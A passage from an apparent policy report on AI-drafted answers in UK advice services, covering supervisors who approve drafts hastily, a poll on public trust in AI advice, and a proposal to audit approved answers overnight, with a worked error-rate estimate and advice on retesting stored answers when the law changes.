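Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would go further by involving people in individual decisions that AI systems make and giving benefit recipients a say in whether an agency uses AI at all. But they warn that a person who considers an algorithm's output does not necessarily decide better than one working alone. Their report deals largely with systems that help decide who gets benefits or care, where an error takes effect more directly than in a draft for an adviser. Their warning still applies to a supervisor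 who approves drafts in a hurry, so keeping the supervisor is not enough to make a service safe.

The public also seems cautious about AI advice. In AdviceUK's poll, 81% agreed that AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems. If an AI tool contradicted a free advice service, 47% said they would follow the service and 12% the tool. The poll did not cover whether an experienced adviser should need a supervisor's approval.

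### Auditing answers after approval

A checker could also run overnight on answers that supervisors have already approved. This adds no delay and can't distract anyone during a review. It could also give the service what approval rates lack, an estimate of how many approved answers are wrong:

error rate = share with flags × error rate among flagged answers + share without flags × error rate among unflagged answers

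Suppose a service approved 1,000 answers in a month and the checker flagged something in 400 of them. Experts recheck 100 flagged answers and find 15 wrong, then recheck 100 unflagged ones and find three wrong. The estimated error rate is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 3% = 7.8%, or about 78 answers. Rechecking only flagged answers would have missed about 18 of those. The experts should also look for omissions, which the checker doesn't detect.

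The client may already have acted on the advice by the time it is audited. An audit helps that client only if the service can still reach them, so it should run within days when there is a deadline. GOV.UK Chat's live monitoring is the nearest existing practice, but the team has not published how many errors it finds.

Audits would also suit the bank of approved answers that Citizens Advice wanted to build. No sample can show that such a bank is "100% accurate". If experts checked 300 randomly chosen uses and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. An answer that was right for one client may be wrong for the next, and a change in the law can make it wrong for everyone. A checker could retest a stored answer whenever one of its source pages changed and, if the sources no longer supported it, withdraw it until a supervisor had read it again.
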